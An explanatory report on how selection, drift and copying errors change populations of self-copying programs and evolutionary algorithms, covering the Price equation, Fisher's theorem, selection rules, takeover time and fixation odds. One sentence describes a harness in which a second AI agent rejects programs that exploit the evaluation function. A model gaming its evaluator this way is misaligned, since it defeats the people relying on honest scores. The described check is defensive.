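# How selection and redundancy filters change populations of self-copying software

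## What does it take for copies of a program to evolve?

Evolution is change in the make-up of a population over generations. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but computer programs can evolve too, because a computer can copy a program, alter the copy, and delete some copies while keeping others. A *population* of software is all the copies of a program, identical or slightly different, that exist at one time, including those in storage. A *variant* is a copy whose code or settings differ from its parent's. Engineers breed programs this way to find better algorithms, and researchers let programs multiply inside simulated computers to study evolution itself. In both cases, something filters the copies. Selection keeps more of the variants that perform or reproduce well, while a redundancy filter is a rule that discards or penalises variants too similar to others already present.

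### The conditions

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea of natural selection in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares nature to a breeder of dogs or pigeons, since food, disease and predators in effect determine which animals leave young. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced the idea to three conditions. Individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in that success. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so the same logic covers molecules, cells and whole species. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the mixture still evolves if one strain divides faster.

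The biologist Mark Ridley's textbook gives four conditions for natural selection, and he holds that it does not occur if any of them fails. For programs, these are copying, differences between the copies, inheritance of those differences, and unequal success at leaving copies. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), compares rival formulations and notes that Ridley lists reproduction as a separate condition.

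A store that holds four programs is enough to show the effect of each condition. Three of the programs are identical and take 10 seconds to finish a task. The fourth differs from them by one line and takes 8 seconds. Once per generation, a rule picks the two fastest programs, breaking ties at random, writes two copies of each into a new store and deletes the originals. The table gives the running times in the store, first with every condition in place and then with each one removed.

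| Missing condition | Start | After one generation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10, 8 | 10, 10, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| Copying (the rule only deletes the slower half) | 10, 10, 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 8 |
| Differences | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Inheritance (each copy has a one-in-four chance of needing 8 seconds, whatever its parent) | 10, 10, 10, 8 | one 8 in four, on average | one 8 in four, on average |
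| Unequal success (every program leaves one copy) | 10, 10, 10, 8 | 10, 10, 10, 8 | 10, 10, 10, 8 |

When no condition is missing, the variant reaches *fixation*, meaning its descendants make up the whole population, and the average running time falls from 9.5 seconds to 9 and then to 8. Deletion without copying also raises the variant's share. Ridley's conditions exclude such culling, whereas the biologist John Endler counts differences in survival as differences in fitness. Godfrey-Smith treats culling as one part of evolution by natural selection that does not suffice alone. In software, one more round of culling would leave the store with almost nothing to delete.

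Even in the full set-up, evolution stops once four identical 8-second programs fill the store, and it cannot resume until a *variation operator* creates new differences. This operator can be a random copying error, the mixing of two programs, or a language model's rewrite. Copies do not have to be exact. On Godfrey-Smith's account, if the other conditions hold, it is enough that a parent and its offspring resemble each other more than individuals drawn at random from the two generations do.

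### Code and behaviour

When an altered line of code shortens a program's running time, it changes the program's behaviour. Code corresponds to what biologists call genotype, and behaviour to phenotype. Copies inherit the code, but selection acts on the behaviour, and how much a change in code matters depends on the program's surroundings.

Lewontin's review describes an experiment in which Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube. They obtained a mutant RNA that resisted a substance that slows the copying. With the substance present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so after 41 minutes the mutant would have doubled about twenty times and the original ten. From equal starting numbers, that would give more than a thousand mutant molecules for each original one. Without the substance, both doubled every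 minute, so the mutant was a *neutral variant*, one whose difference does not affect its *fitness*, the number of copies it can expect to leave.

A faster sorting routine gives a program no advantage if every list it sorts has two items. Two programs can have quite different code and do exactly the same thing, which complicates any rule for identifying duplicates.

### Who does the copying

In the four-place store, an outside rule measured, copied and deleted the programs, so the store is an *evolutionary algorithm*, a search method in which an outside procedure copies, alters and selects candidate solutions. A *digital organism* is a program that copies itself inside a simulated computer and can mutate. It competes with its neighbours for memory to write copies into and processor time to run them. Because its own code contains the copying instructions, a mutation can leave it unable to reproduce.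 This distinguishes it from a candidate in an evolutionary algorithm, where a mutation may reduce the candidate's score to zero but can't alter the copying procedure.

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, describe evolutionary algorithms as artificial selection and self-copying programs as natural selection, and they regard the difference as fundamental. Godfrey-Smith gives that distinction no theoretical importance within biology. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the four conditions determine whether a population evolves under either kind of selection. The kind of selection affects whether the population evolves towards a score that somebody wrote down or towards whatever leaves more copies.

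When programs copy themselves, how soon they copy can matter as much as how many copies they make. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which type A splits in two every day and type B every two days. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. But the number of As doubles each day, while the number of Bs grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41. A population that starts with one of each has 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days.

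Schmidgall and Hays also built a system that sits between the two types. Its organisms were small neural networks in a row of 32 cells, each steering a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. At every time step, a network had some chance of leaving a copy in a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty, with random noise added to the copy's weights. A network died when its pole tipped too far, and the system did not score networks. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. Near the 225th, the average jumped to 1,500. A network that never dropped the pole appeared after the 300th, and its copies soon filled the row. The noise changed only the weights, which serve as the code here, and survival depended only on balancing the pole. The networks did not copy themselves; the system copied them, so they are not digital organisms in the strict sense. Once networks stopped dying,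 no cells came free, so copying and evolution stopped.

Digital organisms and evolutionary algorithms have separate origins. Digital organisms came from games. In Darwin, which programmers at Bell Labs devised in 1961, programs competed to stop one another from running. In Core War, from 1984, a program could win by copying itself so fast that its opponent ran out of computing resources. Later, the biologist Thomas Ray observed self-copying programs evolving in Tierra, and Avida gave extra processor time to organisms that solved logic problems. Evolutionary algorithms began largely as engineering. In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin used mutation and selection to optimise physical designs, while Lawrence Fogel and John Holland developed related methods in the United States. Around 1990, John Koza extended the approach to whole programs.

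### The loop of an evolutionary algorithm

Schmidgall and Hays give the classic procedure in five steps: generate a random population, assign each individual a fitness from an objective that somebody has defined, select individuals by fitness, make a new population by varying the old one, and repeat from the second step. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the selection step favours fitter variants.

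The classic variation operators blindly change symbols or swap chunks of code, and many such changes simply break a program. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to make the changes instead. *T-GADE* (2026) lists the early steps: *Evolution through Large Models*, in which a language model mutated programs; Promptbreeder, which evolved both the written instructions given to a model and the instructions for mutating them; and FunSearch, in which a model made proposals and a program ran and scored them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that pairs the company's Gemini models with automated evaluators. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that algorithms optimised by the system were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure, though this is the company's account of its own product.

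Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, set out the loop that these systems share:

1. A database holds the population, each program with its scores and the model's notes on it.
2. The system picks one or more parents, by chance but with the odds tilted towards high scores.
3. A language model reads one parent and proposes an edit (a mutation), or reads several and combines their ideas (a crossover).
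4. An evaluation function, which the user supplies, runs the new program and scores it, and the program joins the database.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that evolution usually runs for hundreds to thousands of cycles, starting from one seed program. The paper's system adds a check in which a second AI agent rejects programs that exploit the evaluation function instead of solving the problem. Many systems also keep the programs diverse by dividing the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

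This loop filters programs when it selects parents and again when it deletes programs. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. The language model controls neither step, so this is artificial selection, however well the model rewrites programs. *PathWise* (2026) describes evaluation and selection as external to the model, which only generates candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's evaluator is deterministic code.

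Liang and colleagues stress that a language model's edits are deliberate, whereas classic mutations are random. Some definitions of Darwinian evolution require random variation, which would exclude such systems. Godfrey-Smith reasonably omits this requirement, because a population with directed variation can still change when some variants leave more copies. He grants that selection may then explain less of the result. If a language model improves nearly every program it edits, the population improves even if the filter contributes very little. If the model ignored the parent and wrote each program from scratch, the copies would inherit nothing, as in the fourth row of the table.

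### Two meanings of drift

People use the phrase "evolutionary drift" for two different things. Geneticists use it to mean random change. In 1931 Sewall Wright described how gene frequencies in a limited population change slightly by chance from one generation to the next, and how these changes can add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws a large sample will get roughly the urn's mix of colours, but a small handful may look quite different. Wright later broadened the term to cover fluctuations in mutation, migration and selection, and in 1963 Cain and Currey objected that grouping these together would cause confusion.

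It is clearer to use *drift* only in its genetic sense of random change in the shares of variants, caused by chance in which programs leave copies. Outside genetics, the word often means any slow, long-run shift. Linguists have used it for related languages that independently change in the same direction, which is nearly the opposite of the genetic sense. A sustained trend in a population's average traits is better called *directional change*.

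Selection can produce directional change. So can biased variation, in which the variation operator itself tends to push one way. A language model with a habit of adding error checks would lengthen the programs in a population even if length had no bearing on their scores. The Price equation, which Godfrey-Smith discusses at length, keeps the two apart:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

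Here z is the trait, and w is the number of copies a program leaves, divided by the population's average. The covariance Cov(w, z) is negative when programs with low z leave more copies. The last term is the average difference in z between a program's copies and the program itself, with each program weighted by how many copies it leaves. In the first generation of the four-place store, the covariance is −0.5 seconds and the last term is zero, so the average falls from 9.5 to 9 seconds. If the copying step also slowed every copy by half a second, the last term would be +0.5 and the average would stay at 9.5, even though selection was just as strong. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case of this kind, taken from the philosopher Robert Brandon, as a counterexample to the claim that the usual conditions guarantee change.

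The covariance does not distinguish selection from chance, though. Suppose a lottery picks the two parents and ignores speed. Half the time it draws the 8-second program and a slow one, and the next generation looks the same as it would under the speed rule, with the same covariance of −0.5. For Godfrey-Smith, a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction. One short history of a population may not reveal whether they do, but repeated runs can, at least in software, where a run is easy to repeat. After two generations, the variant always fills the store under the speed rule, while under the lottery it does so one time in twelve and vanishes seven times in twelve.

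## How does a filtering rule change the mix of copies?

The faster variant filled the four-place store in two generations. In a larger population the same process takes longer, and a short formula gives its pace. Suppose a variant makes up a share p of N programs, and each of its copies leaves f copies on average. The next generation then contains N × p × f copies of the variant. All the programs together leave N × f̄ copies, where f̄ is the average fitness of the population. The variant's new share, p′, is the ratio of these two numbers:

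p′ = p × f / f̄

N cancels out, and so does anything that multiplies every program's fitness by the same factor. For example, if a full store deletes half of all new copies at random, the deletions don't change the expected shares. A variant's share grows when its fitness is above average. As it spreads, it pulls the average up towards its own fitness, so its share eventually grows more slowly.

Suppose a variant starts as 1 copy in 1,000 and leaves 10% more copies than each of the other 999 programs, which are all alike. In the first generation its share rises from 0.1% to about 0.11%. The ratio of the variant to the rest is easier to follow than the share, because the average number of copies cancels out and the ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 1 to 1 when 1.1^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.1, or about 72.5. The variant therefore makes up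 more than half the population from the 73rd generation.

| Generation | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 73 | 100 | 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant's share | 0.1% | 0.26% | 1.1% | 10.5% | 51% | 93% | 99.9% |

The variant's share seems almost unchanged for fifty generations, then rises from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths in about 46. *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) gives the exact solution for any number of competing variants. A variant's share after t generations is its starting share times its fitness to the power t, divided by the sum of these products over all variants. The paper checks this formula against a simulation of 200 individuals, in which one started with 1.5 times the fitness of the rest, and the two curves agree closely. But the formula ignores chance, and a lone copy can easily vanish in the first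 few generations, however fit it is.

### The Price equation, term by term

The share rule follows one variant at a time. An engineer may care more about an average, such as the typical running time or score of the programs in a database. The Price equation, which the previous section used to separate selection from biased variation, follows from the same bookkeeping. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines. Parent i makes up a share q_i of the population and has the trait value z_i. Its relative fitness w_i is the share its offspring make up, divided by q_i, which is the f / f̄ of the share rule. Its offspring have the average trait value z_i + Δz_i. The new population average is the sum of q_i w_i (z_i + Δz_i) over all parents. Subtracting the old average leaves:

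change = [Σ q_i w_i z_i − Σ q_i z_i] + Σ q_i w_i Δz_i

Relative fitness always averages 1, so the part in square brackets is the covariance of w and z, which is the selection term. Gardner calls the remaining sum transmission.

The selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. Gardner points out that this is true even when the line fits the data badly. The term is zero if all programs have the same value of z, or if z is uncorrelated with fitness. If z is 1 for one particular variant and 0 for everything else, the covariance is p(f / f̄ − 1), which is the share rule in another form.

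The split between selection and rewriting is easy to compute. Suppose the programs in a database score 50 on average, the parents that a rule picks average 60 (counting each parent once for every copy it leaves), and their rewritten offspring average 58. Selection contributed +10 and rewriting −2. A different system might pick parents averaging 51 and produce offspring that also average 58. The population again improves by 8 points, but selection accounts for one of them and rewriting for seven.

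The equation holds for any population because it only rearranges definitions, so it predicts nothing. Van Veelen and colleagues called it correct but vacuous, and compared it to a footballer who says that his team will win by scoring more goals. Gardner replies that this answer is what somebody needs who doesn't yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation likewise defines selection. The objection is right about forecasting, since next month's covariance can't be calculated from a log of last month's copies. It matters less when the equation is used to divide up a change that has already happened. Even then, some of the covariance may be luck, as it was when a lottery picked the parents. To remove the luck, Gardner replaces the number of copies each parent left with its expected number.

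### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930, four decades before Price's equation. It follows from the equation if the trait z is fitness itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the version for separate generations. If each variant keeps the same fitness over time and copies are exact, the transmission term vanishes and

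change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. Suppose half the programs leave 1 copy each and half leave 2. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. The share rule gives the same result, since the half that leaves 2 copies grows to two-thirds of the population and the new average is 1.67. The average keeps rising until the fittest variant in the original population has displaced all the others, at which point the variance is zero and the average stays at 2.

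Exact copying is a strong assumption. If a quarter of the new copies in the same example are broken and have a fitness of zero, average fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.25, even though selection still adds 0.17. Harris notes that most mutations in living things reduce fitness, so a population settles where the gains from selection balance the losses from mutation. In his model of AI systems that design their own successors, average fitness need not rise either.

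Average fitness can also fall when copying is perfect, if a variant's success depends on its neighbours. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes a population in which selfish individuals do better than their peers but make life worse for everyone. In a hypothetical software version, modest programs each write 2 − g copies per round, where g is the share of greedy programs. Greedy programs take processor time from their neighbours and write 20% more copies than modest ones. When half the programs are greedy, modest ones write 1.5 copies, greedy ones write 1.8, and the average is 1.65. In the next round the greedy share is about 55% and the average is 1.61. Selection raised the average by 0.014, but the extra crowding lowered it by 0.050. Once every program is greedy, the average is 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of only modest programs.

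Fisher had allowed for this, since his theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from natural selection. He attributed the rest to deterioration of the environment. For decades biologists read the theorem as a statement about the total change. According to Gardner, they did so uncritically until simple models showed that average fitness can fall, and then many dismissed the theorem as wrong. Price showed that it is mathematically sound as a partial result, and Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, states it in the same partial form. Gardner thinks the partial result is the useful one because it identifies which individuals' traits will spread. In the example, greed does spread, but the theorem does not settle whether the population as a whole gets better. Mixing programs together can also lower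 the average. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* cites models in which average fitness falls because recombination, the biological counterpart of crossover, reshuffles several genes at once.

### How a rule picks parents

So far this report has taken each variant's number of copies as given. An evolutionary algorithm starts with scores, and a selection rule turns those scores into numbers of copies. Ragusa (2023), in *Harnessing the Complexity of Natural Evolution to Enhance Evolutionary Algorithms*, points out that researchers often call the score "fitness", although a program's reproductive success can only be measured afterwards, by counting its offspring. The same scores can produce quite different numbers of copies under different rules.

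Under *fitness-proportional selection*, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. The usual procedure works like a roulette wheel:

1. Add up all the scores.
2. Give each program a slice of the wheel equal to its score divided by the total.
3. Draw a random point on the wheel and copy the program whose slice contains it.
4. Repeat until the new generation is full.

*Truncation selection* sorts the programs by score, keeps a fixed fraction from the top, and gives every survivor the same number of copies. The four-place store used this rule to keep the two fastest programs. *Tournament selection* draws a few programs at random, copies the one with the best score, puts them all back, and repeats until the new generation is full. The number drawn each time is the tournament size, s.

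The table shows how many copies each of four programs can expect when the next generation also has four places.

| Rule | Score 10 | Score 20 | Score 30 | Score 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Fitness-proportional, after adding 1,000 to every score | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1.015 |
| Truncation, best half | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tournament, s = 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
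| Tournament, s = 7 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 3.47 |

Adding the same large constant to every score nearly abolishes selection under the proportional rule, but has no effect on truncation or tournaments, which use only the order of the scores. Proportional selection also weakens as a population improves, because the scores bunch together near the top and the copies' chances of being selected become almost equal. Programmers often compensate by rescaling the scores, for instance by raising them to a power.

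Tournaments are also practical. Xie and Zhang, in *Sampling Issues of Tournament Selection in Genetic Programming*, a study of algorithms that evolve whole programs, note that a designer can increase selection pressure just by raising s. Each draw needs only a handful of scores, so many processors can run tournaments in parallel without sorting the whole population, which may contain millions of programs.

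### Takeover time

Researchers compare rules by how fast each would fill a population with copies of its best member if no new variants appeared. Günter Rudolph defines this *takeover time* as the expected number of rounds of selection needed, starting from a single copy of the best member. A shorter takeover time means stronger selection pressure.

Goldberg and Deb's estimate for tournaments starts from the programs that are not copies of the best. Call their share Q. A tournament has a winner from this group only if all s programs in the draw belong to it, which happens with probability Q^s. So Q becomes Q^s in the next generation, and after t generations it has become the starting value raised to the power s^t. In a population of n programs with a single best one, Q starts at 1 − 1/n. Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when just one inferior program remains, so that Q = 1/n.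 Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − 1/n) is very close to −1/n for large n, gives s^t = n ln n, and therefore

t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For n = 1,000 the numerator is 6.91 + 1.93 = 8.84, so takeover takes about 12.8 generations with a tournament size of 2 and about 4.5 with a size of 7. These times do not depend on the best program's margin over the others. When s = 2, a variant that is 10% better than the others and one that is barely better both take over in about 13 generations. The proportional rule would need 145 generations to bring the 10% variant to the same 999 copies in 1,000.

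Proportional selection can be much slower than that. Goldberg and Deb put its takeover time at roughly n ln n generations when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is about 6,900 generations for 1,000 programs. It eliminates the worst programs quickly, but the best program scores only about 0.1% more than the runner-up, so displacing the runner-up takes most of the time.

Deletion rules can also exert strong selection pressure. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, an algorithm that creates one new individual at a time and removes the worst one in the population. Even if parents were chosen regardless of score, the best individual's share would grow by a factor of about 2.7 for every n births in a population of n, because it is never deleted. If parent selection also strongly favours high scorers, the factor reaches about 7.4, and copies of the best individual fill a population of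 1,000 after the equivalent of 3.5 generations. A program database that always removes its lowest-scoring entry when full applies the same pressure, whatever odds it uses to pick parents.

Takeover time leaves out variation, but real populations keep producing new programs, so Xie and Zhang call it a static measure. Goldberg and Deb use it more modestly, as a guide to how long an algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main way of finding anything new.

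*Loss of diversity* is the proportion of programs that are never chosen as parents in one round of selection, and so leave no copies. For tournaments of size s = 2, a formula by Blickle and Thiele gives a loss of 25%, and for s = 7 it gives 62%. *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* found that tournaments should lose many more programs than this. Xie and Zhang explain that the older formula measures the loss of distinct scores, not of programs. Their corrected formula gives about 43% at s = 2 and 67% at s = 7 for a large population in which every program has a different score.

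### Settling too early

Fast takeover can do harm because the best program in the early generations is often not an ancestor of the best program possible. Biologists and programmers picture the possible programs as a landscape in which similar programs lie close together and better ones stand higher. A *local optimum* is the top of a hill, where every small change makes the program worse, although a higher hill may exist elsewhere. *Premature convergence* happens when a population gathers on such a hill before finding anything better.

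Suppose 1,000 programs sort lists, and most are polished versions of a simple method that swaps neighbouring items. One variant has begun to split the list in half and sort the halves separately. A finished version would be far quicker on long lists, but the half-built one ranks only in the middle of the population. With tournaments of two, it leaves one copy per generation on average. With tournaments of seven, it leaves 0.11, and after three generations at the same rank its expected number of descendants is about 0.001. Meanwhile the polished programs have multiplied. Crossover can no longer help, because mixing two identical programs gives the same program back, and small mutations produce only programs similar to those already in the population.

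Experiments support the idea that a population sometimes has to get worse before it gets better. Ragusa describes a 2013 experiment in which Covert and colleagues prevented harmful mutations in an evolutionary algorithm. The population adapted less well because it could not cross the low-fitness valleys between hills. He also cites a 2018 finding by Oliveto and colleagues that selecting only the fittest hinders adaptation on landscapes with many local optima. According to *Fitness Uniform Deletion*, the risk of getting stuck is greatest when limited resources keep the population small or when the landscape has many large, misleading hills.

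Weakening selection is not enough by itself. Xie and Zhang explain in *Tuning Selection Pressure in Tournament Selection* that a search with no selection pressure samples programs at random, while one with very high pressure only climbs toward the nearest local optimum. Goldberg and Deb see some merit in starting with weak selection and strengthening it later. They also describe the opposite tactic of converging fast and relying on mutation to recover what was lost, which they expect to work only on easy problems. Another remedy is to preserve variety directly, for example with fitness sharing, which lowers the score of programs that resemble many others.

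Xie and Zhang doubt that a simple schedule is enough, because the stages that need strong and weak selection seem to come in no fixed order. Tournament size is also a crude control. After a few generations, many programs have the same score, and programs with equal scores form groups that compete as blocks. If the better group holds 40% of the population, tournaments of seven raise it to 97% in one generation, whereas they would raise a single best program among 1,000 from 0.1% to only 0.7%. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no search method does best on every problem, and Ragusa concludes from them that the right balance of selection and variation depends on the landscape and on where the population currently is. In practice, designers therefore have to find a suitable tournament size by trial.

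### Programs with equal scores

Selection by score can favor some programs over others only if their scores differ. When a test suite awards one point for each of ten tests, hundreds of quite different programs may all score seven, and a rule based only on scores cannot distinguish them.

When all n programs have the same score, the roulette wheel has n equal slices. A tournament of s programs includes any given program with a probability of about s/n, and that program wins the tie with probability 1/s, so its chance of being copied is 1/n whatever the tournament size. Raising s from 2 to 7 strengthens selection between a seven and an eight, but the choice among the sevens is still random. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, simulated this case by giving every individual a score of 100 and switching off mutation and crossover.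 With the roulette wheel, or with tournaments that return contestants to the pool, only about 63% of individuals became parents in each generation. Populations of 100 still became uniform, after about 205 generations on average under the roulette wheel.

A designer can reduce the loss by changing how the rule draws parents. If no individual competes again in tournaments of two until all the others have competed, about 75% of individuals become parents. A variant of the roulette wheel uses a single spin and n evenly spaced pointers. With equal scores, it copies every individual exactly once, so the population doesn't change.

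Rules based on rank must place one of two tied programs above the other, and the higher one gets more copies. Gulayeva and colleagues therefore advise shuffling the population in every generation. Otherwise, a program could spread merely because the sorting routine lists it first.

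## When does chance decide instead of selection?

The share rule gives a variant's average result over many runs, but a single run can end quite differently, especially when the population is small or the variant is new.

### Drift as repeated sampling

Suppose a store holds N programs of equal fitness, and each program in the next generation is a copy of one drawn at random from the current generation. A variant with share p gets pN copies on average, but the actual number varies by chance. The standard deviation of its new share is √(p(1 − p)/N). If the variant makes up half the population, its share typically changes in one generation by about 16 percentage points in a store of 10 programs and by about 1.6 points in a store of 1,000.

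The next draw starts from the new share, so the variant's share has no tendency to return to a half. *Structural Drift* describes how sampling leads the variant to fix or go extinct, even though the expected number of copies never changes.

A neutral variant that starts as a single copy among N programs has a 1 in N chance of taking over the population. Its expected number of copies stays at 1 in every later generation, and it must eventually have either N copies or none, so it must reach N copies in an average of one run out of N. In a population of 1,000, a neutral variant therefore takes over 0.1% of the time. About 37% of such variants vanish in the first draw.

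### The chance of taking over

The geneticist Motoo Kimura extended this result to variants with an advantage or a disadvantage. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives his formula for any starting share. For organisms with one copy of each gene, which is the case closest to programs, and a variant that starts as a single copy, it becomes

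probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the variant's advantage, so s = 0.1 means it leaves 10% more copies than the other programs. With N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, the top of the fraction is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.181, and the bottom is almost exactly 1, so the variant takes over about 18% of the time. The table shows how the odds depend on N and s.

| Population | 1% worse | Neutral | 0.1% better | 1% better | 10% better |
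|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 0.1% | 0.23% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 10,000 | almost never | 0.01% | 0.20% | 2.0% | 18% |

A variant with a 10% advantage is most likely to disappear while it has only a few copies, so a larger population does not make it safer. If the number of copies each program leaves varies as it would under random draws, about a third of such variants disappear after one generation and three-quarters within ten. A variant that reaches 20 copies takes over about 98% of the time. The smooth rise calculated in the previous section therefore describes only the minority of variants that survive this early stage.

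In the row for 10 programs, a variant that is 1% better takes over the population barely more often than a neutral one, and a variant that is 1% worse does so almost as often. Biologists call such variants *effectively neutral*. The usual rule of thumb is that chance outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than about 1/N, though some authors use 1/(2N). Wilke writes in *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* that larger populations can resolve finer differences in fitness. The boundary is gradual. In a population of 1,000, a variant with an advantage of exactly 1/N, or 0.1%, takes over the population 2.3 times as often as a neutral one, and a variant with a tenth of that advantage does so 1.1 times as often.

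N in these formulas is the *effective population size*, which can be much smaller than the number of files in a store. If a random purge cuts a store of 10,000 programs to ten every generation, the population drifts roughly as a population of ten would.

The advantage s also depends on the selection rule. Suppose a program scores 0.01% higher than 999 others. Under fitness-proportional selection its advantage is 0.0001, well below 1/N, so whether it takes over is almost entirely a matter of chance. In tournaments of two, the same program leaves two copies on average, however small its lead, and takes over about 80% of the time. In tournaments of seven it almost always takes over. Noisy scores make chance matter more. If the lead is one point and each measurement has a random error of about five points, the better program wins a fresh comparison only 56% of the time. In tournaments of two,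 its average number of copies then falls from 2 to about 1.1, and its chance of taking over falls to about 20%. Ragusa proposes measuring the strength of selection by how far a system's behaviour departs from neutral drift.

### When the copies contain errors

Kimura's formula ignores anything that happens to a variant's descendants before the variant reaches fixation. The populations in *From Bad to Good*, a 2006 simulation study of harmful mutations, mutated quickly, so the study uses the formula only as a rough approximation.

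Chance can override advantages much larger than the 1/N rule predicts. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (Nelson and Sanford, 2011) looked for the smallest advantage that selection could use in Avida, which rewards organisms for performing logic operations. The populations had up to 3,600 organisms, with an average of 0.85 mutations per copied genome, and ran for about 10,000 generations. Nelson and Sanford varied the reward for an operation and counted it as evolved if at least half the population could perform it at the end. Operations worth about 7.5% or less did not evolve, and half of those worth about 20% did. The 1/N rule would put the limit near 0.03%.

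Copying errors explain at least part of this, because they destroy an operation while selection is spreading it. Even with Avida's default rewards, which at least double an organism's fitness, the operations that evolved ended up in an average of 84.5% of organisms, and none reached all of them. When Nelson and Sanford lowered the mutation rate to 0.5 per genome, the average rose to 90%.

The chemist Manfred Eigen, who studied the first self-copying molecules, found that errors can overwhelm selection even in a population too large for drift to matter. Suppose a program has L instructions, and the copying process gets each one wrong with probability u. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). If the program leaves σ copies for each one that a mutant leaves, it leaves σ × e^(−uL) perfect ones. It can hold its place only if this number is greater than 1,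 which means

u × L < ln σ

This limit is the *error threshold*. Take a program of 100 instructions that leaves twice as many copies as any of its mutants. To survive, it needs an error rate per instruction below the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 100, or 0.69%. At 0.5%, about 61% of its copies are perfect, and the original settles at 21% of the population. At 0.7%, slightly fewer than half are perfect, so the original dies out even though it still leaves twice as many copies as any mutant. A program of 1,000 instructions with the same advantage would need an error rate below 0.069%.

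The example treats every error as harmful. Harmless errors raise the error rate the program can survive, and they can also help a search reach new programs. If 40% of errors have no effect, only 60 of the 100 instructions count toward this limit, and the program survives error rates up to about 1.2%.

### Slower programs that win

The original program dies out in this example because its mutants, taken together, have become as good as it is at producing more of their own kind. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) makes the same connection using a very simple model. At the threshold, the original has no selective advantage over the mutants, and the switch from the original to the mutants resembles selection for a more robust type.

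The same thing can happen between two good programs. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives an example in which every mutation is either harmless or lethal. One in ten mutations is harmless for program A, and one in five for program B. If half of all copies contain a mutation, 55% of A's copies and 60% of B's survive, so B's descendants grow about 9% faster. If every copy contains one, B's descendants grow twice as fast. If A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B, A wins as long as fewer than about 91% of copies contain a mutation, and B wins above that.

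On a landscape of possible programs where height represents fitness, A sits on a high, narrow hill and B on a lower one with a broad, flat top, where most small changes reduce fitness only slightly. B's victory is therefore called *survival of the flattest*.

Wilke and colleagues tested the idea in 2001. They let 40 strains of digital organisms evolve for 1,000 generations, each in two environments that differed only in mutation rate. The strains from the low-rate environment tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers then had the two strains compete in each of the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed, at a range of mutation rates. Without mutations, one strain in each pair was at least 50% faster than the other, and in two pairs it was more than ten times faster. The strain that was faster without mutations won every time at low mutation rates and died out every time at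 high ones. Wilke and Adami explain that the average fitness of each strain, mutants included, predicts the winner, but the speed of its best individual is not enough. In the pair they show, the slower strain began to win at about 1.25 mutations per copy.

These strains started in equal numbers. In a real population, the tolerant type would first appear as a single slow copy among many fast ones. Wilke and Adami report that such a mutant can still take over if its descendants as a group will eventually outgrow the established strain. Its own speed only slightly affects its chances.

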